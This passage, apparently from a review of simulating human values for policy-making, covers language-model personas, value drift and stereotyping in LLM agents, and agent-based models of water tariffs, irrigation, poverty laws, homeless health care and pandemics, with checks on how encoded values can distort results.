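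The researchers tested the method on 480 people from 12 countries. The agents got 90.78% of survey answers right, the figure the researchers stress, but those answers were already in the profile, so this measures only how much information the summaries preserve. A harder test removed one area and had the agent infer the missing answers from the rest. Accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 52.1% for personas that restate every answer as a sentence. Both figures are somewhat inflated because a prediction counted as correct if it fell in the same range as the true answer.

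The gain was 13.7 points in Britain and 11.1 in the United States, but only 1.0 in Kenya and 0.1 in Egypt. Wang and colleagues suspect that the summaries help most in countries whose people hold more varied and conflicting values. The models may also be more accurate about how values fit together in Western countries. Abels and colleagues found the largest gains in countries like Ghana and Jordan, but their value personas included facts that the other personas lacked. In the study by Wang and colleagues, both personas included the facts, and the experts added only the model's interpretation of them.

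The choice between these methods may depend on how many requests each needs. Writing 14 summaries for each of Barcelona's 1,300 survey respondents takes 18,200 requests, which are made only once. The story method needs four requests for every decision, so simulating 256 households that each make one decision a week would take about 53,000 requests per simulated year.

### Training instead of instructing

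A modeller with access to a language model's weights can also train values into it. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) uses 594 short descriptions of how a person might act on one of Schwartz's ten values. The model rates these descriptions as survey items and is trained to give the ratings that match a chosen value profile.

The study tests the trained model first on survey items it has not seen and then on descriptions of concrete situations. The second test matters for simulations because a model could learn to answer a questionnaire as a universalist would and still simulate households that water their lawns all summer.

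Training the model on a value profile keeps the profile from competing with everything else in a long prompt. But each profile then needs its own trained version of the model, which is feasible for the four household types of La Seu though hardly for 1,300 individuals.

### Personas in a real election

In a study of the Scottish Parliament election of 7 May 2026, He and colleagues compared simulated people with an outcome that their models could not have learned in training. They placed 60 agents in each of the 73 constituencies, with personas based on its census records, and had them cast regional-list votes. For comparison, they shuffled the same personas at random among the constituencies. They ran each version five times, for 43,800 votes in all.

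The error was the share of votes that would have to switch parties to match the real result. It averaged 16.90% with the shuffled personas and 9.05% with the local ones. The local personas did better in 68 of the 73 constituencies and in all five runs.

Shuffling preserves the country's overall mix of people, so the improvement must come from matching personas to places. This supports grounding personas in local data, but it isn't evidence about values, because the personas came from a census. To test values, the researchers would have to add value profiles and shuffle them among personas of the same age, education and constituency.

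The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, a forecast based on how each constituency voted last time. The models could not have been trained on the 2026 result, but they may well have learned which parts of Scotland favour which party. The researchers hid place names and event identities from the agents in two other case studies, on traffic in a storm and on the spread of news about the Higgs boson, but they describe no such masking for the election.

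### Whether agents express the values they are given

A simulated resident can vote in one reply, but residents who discuss a water tariff for months must express their values repeatedly. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) examined two ways agents can fail to do this. An agent may never express its assigned values, or may express them at first and lose them later.

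The researchers created 1,238 agents from World Values Survey respondents. Each had a biography of about 100 words, a position on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and a randomly chosen conversational style. Pairs from different cultures exchanged messages on one of 15 topics, such as whether farmers in dry regions should face limits on water. There were 3,895 conversations, about six per agent, and after each one the program added a summary to the agents' memories. The researchers then used a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge which values each agent had expressed.

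To pass the strict test, an agent had to lean clearly towards its assigned side. The last column comes from a smaller run with 82 agents whose personas contained values but no demographic details.

| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start | Changed later | Expressed values at the start, no demographics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 68.3% |
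| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.0% |

Most agents failed at the start, and few changed afterwards. Atif and colleagues liken the low rate of change to the stability of human values, but several features of the study also favour that result. The researchers told every agent that values are "deeply ingrained" and change only with time and repeated engagement. They also compared each agent's first two conversations with its whole history, and those two make up about a third of the average history. Finally, an agent that falls back on the model's own values from the beginning can remain stable without having expressed the values of the person it represents.

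The judge's accuracy is also in doubt, because its agreement with two human readers was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If it misreads an agent in the same way both times, the agent will appear to fail at the start and not change later, which is the pattern the study reports. The true failure rate could therefore be well below one half. Stronger models might also do better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemma 4 E4B is small.

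A persuasive style was the best predictor of failure, multiplying the odds by about 3.3 on two of the models and by 5 on GPT-4o. If half of the other agents failed, five times the odds would mean that 83% of the persuasive ones did. Agents trying to win an argument may say whatever sounds best, whether or not it fits their values. If a council simulates a public debate, this problem is likely to be worst among the most active speakers.

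Removing the demographic details seems to help, but part of the improvement may come from the different mix of values among the agents. The smaller run covered every combination of values evenly, while the main run followed the survey, and some combinations are much easier for the models to express than others.

The length of the value description may matter too. These agents had a biography and only a brief label for each of the two value axes. Wang and colleagues gave their agents 13 detailed summaries and had eight of them debate for 40 rounds whether to accept newcomers, alongside the same model without a persona. The model without a persona was the most welcoming throughout. The agents based on native-born Americans and Russians stayed below 50 on a 100-point scale, so a detailed profile can apparently overcome the default. Both studies used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but nobody has compared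 short and long profiles in the same conversations.

A modeller can interview every agent before the simulation begins and check whether its answers fit its profile. Rewriting the personas of agents that fail is safer than deleting those agents, because agents with moderate values fail most often and deletion would leave the simulated town with too few moderates.

### Changing how common a value is

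Once a persona affects an agent's behaviour, a modeller can vary how many agents have it and observe the effect on the community. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this in *Human Values Matter* (2026), using a simulated settlement called CIVA. Its 25 residents all run on GPT-4o and have no biographies. A prompt emphasises one of Schwartz's ten values, suppresses it, or leaves the model unchanged.

Residents work in three factories and share what each produces. A factory's efficiency depends on the number of workers:

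efficiency = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3 × (workers − 6)))

A factory runs at half its capacity with 6 workers and at 86% with 12. Every resident consumes about one unit a day and dies if it runs out. Residents can look for a better workplace, raise new residents, give things away, or attack each other. They also send messages and remember recent days.

At full capacity, the three factories together would produce 25 units a day, just enough for 25 residents. Since efficiency never reaches 1, the settlement always starts out producing less food than it needs. Its residents begin with stocks of 7 to 9 units, so they have about a week to organise themselves.

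When every resident had the same prompt, suppressing benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low. Conformity made almost no difference, and suppressing tradition produced a brief boom.

The researchers then gave the prompt to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of residents. Suppressing benevolence changed the outcome sharply at around 25%, while emphasising power did so at around 75%. If real communities had thresholds like these, even a small error in a value survey could put a neighbourhood on the wrong side of one. In the Barcelona example, a share estimated from 11 respondents had a standard error of 15 percentage points, which is large enough to do this. But the study can't locate the thresholds precisely, because it tested only five levels with a few runs at each.

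As one might expect, residents with an emphasis on power betrayed and deceived others more often. But they also cooperated more, and benevolent residents flattered more. Suppressing power did not make the settlement safer. Zhang and colleagues estimated the gap between its stable population and the level below which it tends to collapse. The gap was 19.0 residents with no value prompt, 11.2 with power suppressed and 5.4 with benevolence suppressed.

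These results don't establish how benevolence affects human groups. Prompts can't change one value without affecting the other nine, and generosity is bound to matter more in a settlement that starts out short of food than in one with plenty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They found similar patterns with a Mistral model but warn that the exact thresholds depend on the model. They also conclude that values affect groups of language-model agents differently from groups of humans. For a policy modeller, the method is more useful than the findings, because it can reveal which values a particular simulation is sensitive to before anyone pays for a survey.

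### Lost differences and stereotypes

The most serious objection to language-model agents is that they make the members of a group too much alike and fill in missing details with stereotypes. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that models which replace human participants can misportray and flatten identity groups. This is a problem for a policy model even if its averages are accurate. Total water use is the same whether every household cuts its use by 10% or half cut theirs by 20% and the rest cut nothing, but in the second case a price rise leaves half the households with no savings to offset it.

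Abels and colleagues found that the answers of all twelve recent models still varied much less than people's. Value personas produced more variety than country labels, but a large gap remained.

The mix of values also changes during conversation. Agents with moderate positions on both axes made up 19.8% of the population that Atif and colleagues assigned. By the end, the judge placed only 13.0% there with GPT-4o, 7.7% with Gemini and 6.6% with Gemma. The share that combined traditional values with a focus on survival grew from 10.3% to 18.4% with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. Some rare combinations also became more common, so a population could pass a check on overall variety even though its mix of values was wrong. People like the Hungarian respondent, who sits in the middle on many questions, are the most likely to be underrepresented.

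These errors are more common for some groups than others. With Gemini, lower-class personas had 2.67 times the odds of failing to express their assigned values, and working-class personas had 1.72 times the odds. A simulation of how a tariff affects poor households would then represent those households least accurately.

Researchers have found partial remedies. Profiles taken from real respondents add differences that a model would not invent, and hedged sentences block some stereotypes. Leaving out demographic details may also help. Without them, the share of moderates held steady with GPT-4o but still shrank with the other two models. A study of who pays for water needs income, but a modeller could leave it out of the prompt and use it only in the program's code, to limit what a household can afford.

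The remaining lack of variety is partly a matter of arithmetic. A model usually gives too much probability to its favourite answer. The standard correction, called raising the temperature, flattens the probabilities, but it also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues add a second step that restores the average:

new probability of answer *r* ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × e^(β × r)

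*T* sets how much to flatten, and the program finds the β that brings the average back. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 100%. In this invented example with five possible answers, *T* is 2. (Rounded figures may not add up exactly.)

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prediction | 1% | 4% | 15% | 75% | 5% | 3.79 |
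| Flattened | 6% | 11% | 22% | 49% | 13% | 3.51 |
| Flattened, average restored | 3% | 7% | 18% | 54% | 19% | 3.79 |

The variance of the answers doubles while the average stays the same. To test the method, the researchers estimated *T* from all but one of the questions and applied it to the one left out. The spread of the corrected answers was much closer to that of real people.

The correction requires real survey answers to estimate *T*, and it adds spread without information about who gives which answer. If the real opponents of a tariff are mostly large families, the corrected simulation may have the right number of opponents but in the wrong households. The correction also works only when the model chooses from a numbered list, so it cannot restore the differences between residents who are talking to each other.

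## Running policy experiments with value-driven agents

A policy experiment runs the same artificial society under two or more policies and compares the results, as the La Seu model did with the old and new water tariffs. Before the first run, the modeller has to settle what the agents value, which affects how they respond to a policy, and whose values will be used to judge which response counts as a success.

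### The order of work

In *Using Agent-Based Simulation to understand the role of values in policy-making*, Perello-Moragues and Noriega simulate a community of farmers who irrigate their crops from one river. Their model is simple enough to illustrate each step of an experiment.

1. State the policy question. Here it is how much water each farmer may take from the river, and whether farms may expand. This also shows what the agents must be able to do, such as irrigate, sell crops, buy land and break the rules.
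2. Choose whose values count. One faction of policymakers wants rural growth, and another wants a healthy river and fairness. The farmers have values of their own.
3. Turn those values into indicators. The first faction looks at the farmers' average money, and the second at the river's monthly flow. The farmers' own view appears as the share of them who are happy.
4. Fix the starting conditions, including the mix of values among the agents, and keep them the same for every policy. The irrigation model starts with equal numbers of two kinds of farmer and covers 30 years.
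5. Run each policy many times. Chance affects who breaks a rule or meets whom, so a single run can make either policy look better than it is.
6. Compare the policies on all the indicators, including the ones their supporters didn't choose.

### Two policies for one river

The growth policy allows each farmer 10,000 cubic metres of water per hectare a year and lets farms expand. The river policy allows 1,000 and bans expansion. Farmers irrigate in an order based on location under the growth policy and on how much money they have under the river policy.

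"Productivist" farmers want money and enough water for their crops. "Environmentalist" farmers care mainly about the volume of water in the river and less about money. Happy farmers obey the water limit. An unhappy productivist who is short of money may ignore it, and one with enough money buys more land if the policy permits. Environmentalists always obey the limit, and once they have enough money they take only half the water their crops need.

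The farmers' average money rose faster under the growth policy, but the river repeatedly fell below the recommended flow. Differences in money between farmers were smaller under the river policy. Each policy did better on its own faction's indicator, so the two factions would rank them differently. Keeping the results separate avoids having to combine money and river flow into one score. The smaller differences between farmers could also count as a gain in fairness, which the river faction says it values, but its main indicator measures only flow.

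The researchers then kept the growth policy and varied the farmers' values. As the rules imply, more farmers were happy when more were productivists. But even when all were environmentalists, nearly half were happy under a policy that went against their values, because they left so much of their allowance in the river. Once productivists joined the community, their higher water use made the environmentalists unhappy.

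Varying the water limit as well changed which policy had the most support. A community of environmentalists was happiest with the strict limit of the river policy, and a community of productivists was happier with a loose one. This reversal follows largely from how the model defines happiness. A less obvious result is that the productivists would never all be happy, however loose the limit, because they all kept expanding their farms until the river couldn't supply them.

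Perello-Moragues and Noriega call this a toy model. They drew on real agricultural data and practices, but assumed the farmers' values. They suggest that opposing factions could use such a model to negotiate. For example, if both sides have already agreed to allow expansion, they can compare how each possible water limit affects the river and farmers' money after 30 years, and settle on one.

*A value-based approach to agent-based simulation for policy assessment* (Perelló Moragues, 2020) develops the method further and applies it to two larger cases, the modernisation of irrigation communities in Spain and a town's water service. In the water service case, the agents include households, the municipality, the water utility, a social movement and three political parties. These groups press for changes in how the town manages its water, so the policy can change during the simulation. In most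 policy experiments, the modeller sets the policy from outside and the agents can only react to it.

### Sixty-four combinations of laws

In the Barcelona model of poverty and discrimination, the laws are fixed, everyone knows and obeys them, and the authorities apply them perfectly. Aguilera and colleagues used the model to test whether discrimination against the poor can be an obstacle to reducing poverty, a hypothesis they had already published in *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making* (2023).

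The model has 100 agents, whose ages, incomes and rents follow the statistics of four city districts. Charities supplied data on people missing from the city's records, such as homeless people. Each agent is employed, unemployed, retired or homeless, and this status determines what it can do. Employed agents have to go to work and all agents have to sleep at night, but from 5 p.m. they choose their own activities.

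Their choices depend on their needs. The satisfaction of each need runs from 0 to 1 and shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step. Its urgency is 1 minus its satisfaction. The agent gives each action a score and picks the highest:

score = sum over all needs of (importance × urgency × satisfaction expected from the action)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that food has an importance of 1 and an urgency of 0.8, and friendship has an importance of 0.6 and an urgency of 0.5. Going to the grocery shop satisfies only food, with an expected satisfaction of 1, so it scores 0.8. An evening out satisfies friendship fully and food a little (0.3), so it scores 0.3 + 0.24 = 0.54, and the agent goes shopping. If the agent goes without company until the urgency of friendship reaches 1, and the urgency of food is still 0.8, the evening out scores 0.84 and the agent chooses it instead. An agent that can't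 afford food can't go shopping, however urgent food is.

Three of the six laws support the poor. Unemployed people receive €700 a month, anyone with no money receives a minimum income of €735 a month, and homeless people receive a home. The charities classed the other three as discriminatory: a €500 fine for sleeping on the street or committing a minor crime, prison for those who can't pay the fine, and eviction for those who run out of money.

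The researchers ran all 64 combinations of the six laws, including no laws at all, ten times each over four simulated months. They measured wealth inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and 1 if one person has all of it. Without any of the laws, the coefficient was about 0.50.

| Laws in force | Change in Gini | Agents in the lowest wealth group |
| --- | --- | --- |
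| None | | 23.8% |
| Unemployment benefit | Fell | 7.9% |
| Minimum income | About +3.5% | 26.6% |
| Housing | About +3.5% | 27.0% |
| Prison for unpaid fines | +18.3% | 37% |
| All three supportive laws | −18.8% | 7.0% |
| All three discriminatory laws | +20.8% | 39.3% |

It would be odd if a minimum income made people poorer, and the figures don't really show that it does. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.02, so the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of

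0.02 × √(2 ÷ 10) = 0.009

A rise of 3.5% is about 0.017, only twice the standard error, and with so many comparisons, a few differences of that size will occur by chance. Running each combination forty times would have halved the standard error.

The share of agents in the lowest wealth group also doesn't show who is in it. With no laws, 28% of this group were homeless. With the housing law alone, the group was about as large, but none of its members were homeless and nearly all were unemployed. A council that saw only the group's size, or only the Gini coefficient, would think the housing law had achieved nothing.

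Inequality was generally higher when more of the laws in force were discriminatory. This fits the hypothesis, but the supportive laws all give poor people something, and the discriminatory ones all take something away. The model may therefore show only that taking money from the poor makes wealth more unequal. To isolate discrimination, the researchers could compare a €500 fine for sleeping rough with a €500 charge on everyone of the same wealth. Most of the low-inequality results also came from combinations that include the unemployment benefit. Since the benefit is itself a supportive law, it could account for much of the trend.

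The model represents the agents' values by how important each need is to them. The researchers tuned these weights until each group behaved plausibly, rather than taking them from a survey. They ran every combination of laws with the same motives, so the experiment can't show whether the ranking would change if people had different priorities.

### From opportunities to a decision process

Wealth is a narrow measure of how well people live. Aguilera and colleagues used the **capability approach** in their work on homelessness. The economist Amartya Sen developed this approach, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum extended it. It judges a policy by what people are really able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that everyone should have, including bodily health, play, and affiliation, which covers relationships with others and being treated with dignity.

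Owning a bicycle, for example, doesn't make everyone mobile. One person can't ride, another lives where the law forbids cycling, and a third is surrounded by snow. Someone who could cycle may still choose to walk because they value tradition and conformity and their neighbours disapprove of bicycles. A person who values stimulation might ride through the snow for fun.

To program this approach, the researchers express it as a **Markov decision process**, a standard way to describe repeated choices in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken.

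| Capability approach | Bicycle example | Decision process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resources | The bicycle | Part of the state (the present situation) |
| Conversion factors | Skill, law, weather | Probabilities of what each action leads to |
| Capabilities | Being able to cycle | Possible actions |
| Choice factors | Values and needs | Rewards |
| Functionings | Actually cycling | Actions taken |

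The translation separates what people do (their functionings) from what they are able to do (their capabilities), a distinction that most simulations lose. For example, two homeless people may both go without a doctor, one because the rules exclude them and the other because they distrust the staff. Their functionings are the same, but only the second has the capability to see a doctor. Changing the rules would help the first person but do little for the second.

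In the plan, needs determine what is urgent and bring short-term rewards, while Schwartz's values determine what is important and bring long-term rewards. Someone who urgently needs shelter may still avoid social services because they strongly value security. Aguilera and colleagues let values override needs in such conflicts, but they have not yet worked out the details.

### Learning to reach a doctor

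The first working version covers access to health care. In Barcelona, people must be registered residents to see a doctor, except in an emergency. Homeless people can register through the city's social services, but many don't. Aguilera and colleagues compared this system with a proposed policy that would give homeless people primary care without registration.

The agents are 8 or 16 homeless people, who move around a grid of 49 squares with 15 social workers. The agents all start ill and lose half a point of health at each step without treatment. Under the current system, an unregistered agent has to be next to a social worker, agree to engage twice, and become registered before it can see a doctor. If its health reaches the minimum, it goes to hospital and leaves the simulation.

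The agents learn through Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the estimate based on what happens. The reward is 0.1 for restoring a capability, -0.05 for losing one, -0.05 for refusing care or contact, and -1 for going to hospital. Penalizing refusal fits poorly with an approach meant to respect the lives people choose, because it counts every refusal as a loss to the person who refuses.

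Unregistered agents needed about 200 attempts to find the best strategy, far more than a real person gets during an illness. So although the simulation can show whether the system leaves a way to reach a doctor, a newly homeless person may well not find it in time.

To compare the two policies, the researchers score each capability at every step:

capability score = total weight of the linked actions that are possible ÷ total weight of all linked actions

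For affiliation, experts weighted engaging with social services at 0.8 and seeing a doctor at 0.2. Under the current system, an unregistered person scores 0.8 if a social worker is nearby and 0 otherwise. The new policy raises these scores to 1 and 0.2. For bodily health, the only linked action is seeing a doctor, so an unregistered person's score rises from 0 to 1. These gains follow from how the scores are defined, so they would appear even if no agent ever went to a doctor.

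The results for health and costs are more informative, because they depend on what the agents do. The new policy did better on every indicator, with more agents ending up healthy and registered, and lower total spending. The model charges €30 for a doctor's visit and €1,000 for a hospital admission, so preventing one admission pays for 33 visits. Doubling the number of homeless agents gave each of them fewer chances to meet a social worker, and the researchers conclude that a larger homeless population needs more street workers. But even after the doubling, the simulation had almost one worker per homeless agent. At that ratio, Barcelona would need about 1,000 street workers for the people it counted sleeping rough in 2022.

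Trust, the main factor in agents' choices in this version, is less well supported. There was little real data, so the researchers generated artificial records of meetings between homeless people and social workers, designed to match overall statistics from charities. From these records, they estimated how a person's characteristics affect their willingness to engage. This tests whether the method can recover relationships the researchers put into the data, but it can't show what makes real people trust a social worker. In the resulting profiles, people who had met social workers more often trusted them less, which makes it hard to conclude that more meetings build trust.

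The researchers also added trust to the rewards. They meant distrust to make certain actions less attractive only while an agent was learning, without changing its best strategy. But the low-trust agents took longer routes to recovery, so either they hadn't finished learning or the adjustment affected more than the researchers intended.

The motives in this model came from social workers, doctors and charities, not from a survey of homeless people's values. The researchers did not test whether changing the level of trust would change the ranking of the two policies. They also have not yet repeated the experiment with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's chance events.

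### A pandemic with and without values

People's values can influence whether they follow health advice during a pandemic. In *The Role of Values in Pandemic Management*, Wildman, Hodulik and Shults (2024) added values to The Artificial Organization, an existing simulation that helps organisations manage outbreaks. The values relate to political ideology. They can spread between agents, and they affect compliance, as political values did in the United States during COVID-19.

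The researchers measured the effect by switching these values on and off, according to Melnyk and colleagues, who list the model among those without empirical data on values. The values had a considerable influence on the simulated pandemic. Wildman and colleagues suggest that health messages might work better if they appealed to people's values instead of only urging compliance. They left the comparison with real data to a later paper.

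A health authority needs to know whether values change which policy is best, so the modeller has to run every policy with values switched on and again with them switched off. Doing this for a single policy directly shows how much values matter in the model, but not whether they change the choice of policy. If the modeller has added a rule that links values to compliance, infections will almost certainly change when the rule is active.

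| Infections | Strict rule | Advice only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values off | 200 | 300 |
| Values on, case 1 | 260 | 340 |
| Values on, case 2 | 360 | 340 |

In the first case, values raise both forecasts, but the strict rule is still better. In the second, so many people reject the strict rule that advice works better. Values affect the results in both cases but should change the authority's decision only in the second.

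### Countries as agents

Ale Ebrahim Dehkordi, Melnyk and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Interplay Between National Strategies and Value Change*, asked whether changes in a society's values led governments to change their COVID-19 rules. Their agents are countries, which they left unnamed to avoid claiming to predict what a particular country would do. Each country has scores for openness to change and conservation, which always add up to 1. The researchers calibrated this part of the model with data on Schwartz's values from the European Social Survey. They assumed that a government shares the combined values of its citizens.

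Every two weeks, each country checks its infections, unemployment and freedom of movement. If any of them is outside the range it tolerates, the country may change its values, and it changes its strategy. Dissatisfied countries that started out open become less open, and the others become more so. A country can find a new strategy in four ways:

- It can follow a program trained on the measures that real governments took in similar conditions.
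- It can copy another country.
- It can switch on one measure at random.
- It can tighten its rules as cases rise.

The trained program uses the date, the region and the recent number of cases. When the researchers tested it on data not used in training, it was close to the real level of each measure 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the measure.

A strategy combines four kinds of measure, each with a level from 0 to 1:

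strictness = awareness campaigns + 10 × social distancing + 100 × soft lockdown + 1,000 × hard lockdown

The researchers chose these weights themselves. A country with full social distancing and a full soft lockdown scores 110, while one with only a half-strength hard lockdown scores 500. The average strictness of a group of countries therefore depends almost entirely on their hard lockdowns.

When openness rose in the simulation, rules tended to be looser, and when conservation rose, they tended to be stricter. Ale Ebrahim Dehkordi and colleagues found no direct causal link between the two changes. They attribute the pattern to open countries changing their rules more readily in either direction. It may also contribute that both values and rules change only when a country is dissatisfied.

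The researchers deliberately kept values out of the choice of strategy so that they could study the two processes separately. The model can show that values and policies may move together without one directly causing the other, but it can't show that this happened in real governments. It also doesn't rank policies, so it can't be used to test whether values change the ranking. The model is less useful to a health authority choosing between policies than the irrigation model is to a river authority, even though its values come from a survey and the irrigation model's farmers are invented.

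### Use by authorities

No authority appears to have adopted or rejected a policy because of any of these experiments. The health-care model came closest to a real decision. Charities and public bodies in Barcelona had asked for an evaluation of policies under discussion, and Arrels Fundació, a charity for homeless people, shared its proposal for a law with the researchers. Perelló Moragues worked with the water company Aqualia, whose technical staff supported the research. Aqualia gave the project practical knowledge, but it also had a stake in the subject, since a water utility is one of the competing groups in the urban model.

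The pandemic tool has been in practical use for longer, though mostly without political values, which were added later. According to MITRE, an American research organisation, the developers shared an earlier version with universities to help administrators adapt their COVID-19 rules and messages, then extended it to other organisations. So many teams built pandemic models so quickly that researchers began to study whether the models were useful. *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* (2026) reviewed 536 agent-based studies of COVID-19 to assess this.

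For the poverty model, Aguilera and colleagues plan to use a validated synthetic population, test more laws, and report homelessness and evictions as well as the Gini coefficient. They expect officials and charities to find the homelessness and eviction figures more meaningful. A council considering an eviction law, for example, will want to know how many families would lose their homes.

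## How encoded values can distort a policy result, and how to check

When a council pays for a policy experiment whose agents have values, which policy comes out best can depend on a setting that no councillor sees, such as the minimum score at which the program counts a household as caring about nature. An example with invented figures shows how this happens and which checks reveal it.

### A tariff, a campaign and a cut-off

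A town wants to use less water and has money for either a new tariff or a publicity campaign. Its model contains two kinds of household. Those with high scores for universalism already waste little, so a higher price hardly affects them, but they respond to an appeal to protect the river. The others respond to the price and mostly ignore the appeal. The table gives the cuts in water use, assuming every household uses the same amount at the start.

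| | Universalist households | Other households | Town with 35% universalists | Town with 45% universalists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tariff | 5% | 12% | 9.55% | 8.85% |
| Campaign | 20% | 2% | 8.30% | 10.10% |

If *s* is the share of universalist households, the tariff cuts the town's water use by 12 − 7*s* percent and the campaign cuts it by 2 + 18*s* percent. The tariff saves more water when *s* is below 0.4, and the campaign saves more when *s* is above 0.4.

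The share of universalist households depends on the modeller's cut-off. In the 2012 European data, centred universalism scores averaged +0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.63. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off of +0.75 classes 35% of households as universalist and a cut-off of +0.59 classes 45%. A one-step change in a respondent's answer to one of the three universalism portraits shifts her score by 0.29, nearly twice the distance between the two cut-offs. Schwartz's theory doesn't include a cut-off, so a modeller could defend either one, and the council would get opposite advice depending on the choice.

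The usual margin of error would not show the council how much the choice of cut-off matters. In a survey of 1,300 people, a share of 40% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, while the choice of cut-off moves the share by 10 points. The modeller should therefore run the model with every cut-off that someone could reasonably defend. It is also worth running the model without a cut-off, so that each household's response changes gradually with its score.

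The four response figures need the same treatment. The share at which the two policies tie is

break-even share = tariff's lead among others ÷ (tariff's lead among others + campaign's lead among universalists)

With the figures above, this is 10 ÷ (10 + 15) = 40%. Changing only the campaign's effect on universalists gives these results.

| Campaign's effect on universalists | Break-even share | Better policy at 35% | Better policy at 45% |
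| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 50% | Tariff | Tariff |
| 20% | 40% | Tariff | Campaign |
| 25% | 33% | Campaign | Campaign |

If all four response figures could be a quarter too high or too low, the break-even share could lie anywhere from 23% to 61%. The central estimate of 40% also assumes that universalist households and others use equal amounts of water to begin with. If universalist households start out using 20% less, their savings count for less, and the break-even share rises to 45.5%.

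An honest report would state that the tariff saves more if fewer than 23% of households are universalist, that the campaign saves more if over 61% are, and that the model doesn't show which is better in this town. Choosing the wrong policy would matter little, because at both 35% and 45% it saves only 1.25 percentage points less than the better one. If changes in water use vary between households with a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial would need about 4,000 households on each policy to detect that difference reliably. The council would do better to treat the policies as tied on water and decide on cost or fairness.

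### Conclusions that repeat the assumptions

In the model, the campaign will also work best on universalists, because the modeller entered 20% for them and 2% for everyone else. Presenting this result as a discovery about people would be circular.

Circular results are fairly easy to spot, because anyone who has read the rules can predict them without running the program. Modellers can help by writing down the results they expect beforehand and then reporting which ones the runs merely repeated. For example, Wildman and colleagues' advice on health messages may be right, but it follows largely from the link they added between values and compliance. They describe the original simulation as strongly validated, but that validation can't cover a link added later.

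Removing the values is a good test, as long as the modeller says what replaces them. In the example, there are two obvious ways to do it:

- **Delete the rule for universalists**, so that every household responds like the others. The tariff then wins by 12% to 2%, and the gap between this result and the original one shows how much work the rule was doing.
- **Give every household the town's average response.** At a share of 45%, the totals stay at 8.85% and 10.10%, exactly as before.

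The totals stay the same in the second version because the households don't influence one another. The value profiles matter only for working out who saves or applying the results to a town with a different mix of values.

Modellers can reply that they often build values into a model to illustrate an idea, not to prove that values drive behaviour. They can also point to indirect effects that nobody wrote into the rules, such as the shortage of factory jobs in Heidari and colleagues' fishing village. The second reply is a good defence of models whose agents interact, but it doesn't apply to the tariff example, where the result follows from arithmetic alone.

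### Which values count

The example compares the two policies by the water they save. A different list of values would produce a different judgement, and nothing in the output shows when a value has been left off the list.

In *On three ethical aspects involved in using agent-based social simulation for policy-making*, Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues start from a list of twelve public service values, including equity, transparency, social justice and achievement, and work out what each means for a city's water. Achievement becomes the careful use of water and money, with the proportion of reused water as a possible indicator. One indicator for social justice is the percentage of households that use less than 100 litres per person per day, since very low use may mean that people are going without. Suppose a household in the example uses 110 litres per person per day and the tariff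 makes it cut its use by 12%, to about 97 litres. The cut counts as a success on the measure of water saved, but it also raises the percentage of households below 100 litres, which is a warning sign for social justice.

The modeller's own outlook affects such choices. Melnyk and colleagues note that scientists' personal values and moral views may influence their assumptions, often without their noticing. In *Using agent-based simulation to inform policy*, Edmonds and ní Aodha (2019) use Thomas Kuhn's image of "theoretical spectacles", through which people notice only the facts that fit their theory. They consider the danger especially great in agent-based models, because a detailed artificial town is easy to mistake for the real one. A model's popularity adds to the danger, because people take it as a sign of quality and the model spreads further without anyone testing it again.

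The modeller can test how much the choice of theory matters by swapping in another. Suppose Inglehart's index replaces Schwartz's universalism, and 25% of the town's households are post-materialist. If the modeller gives them the universalists' response figures, the tariff saves 10.25% and the campaign 6.5%, so the tariff is now clearly better. But the modeller has no basis for reusing those figures, because the households classed as post-materialist are not the same ones classed as universalist. If the modeller measured responses separately for each group in the same trial, the groups would add up to the same town total under either theory. A large change after the swap therefore means that the modeller assumed the responses instead of measuring them.

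Melnyk and colleagues suggest taking the same idea further by building models of rival theories and seeing which one explains an observed pattern. That would at least give modellers a reason for their choice of theory. The editors say some models of values currently rest on common sense, which psychologists call "folk theory".

Perello-Moragues and Noriega list the choice of values among their open research questions, along with how context changes people's rankings and how to justify one definition of a value over another. They defend simulation on the grounds that it forces modellers to state these choices in a form that others can refute. This is true, provided that the modeller publishes the choices and somebody outside the project tries to refute them.

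### Averages mistaken for people

A 20% cut among universalists is an average. A model that applies it to every universalist agent implicitly assumes that they all respond alike, so households of the same type change together in the output and the two types hardly overlap.

A quick calculation shows whether the gap between types is believable. If 40% of households are universalist, a gap of 18 points between the types corresponds to a correlation of

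18 × √(0.4 × 0.6) ÷ standard deviation of all households' changes

With a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 0.44. The strongest effect Miles found of self-transcendence on caring for others was 0.18. An effect of that size would give a gap of about 7 points between the types. The comparison is rough, because saving water is a different behaviour and the campaign appeals directly to the value. Still, a modeller who assumes a gap of 18 points should have evidence for it.

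The damage is greater if officials use the types to decide how to treat people. Suppose the council sends the campaign only to neighbourhoods the model labels universalist. Many people there won't care about the river, and many who do care will live elsewhere and won't receive it. Language models can also introduce stereotypes, and small survey samples can make neighbourhoods appear to differ when they don't.

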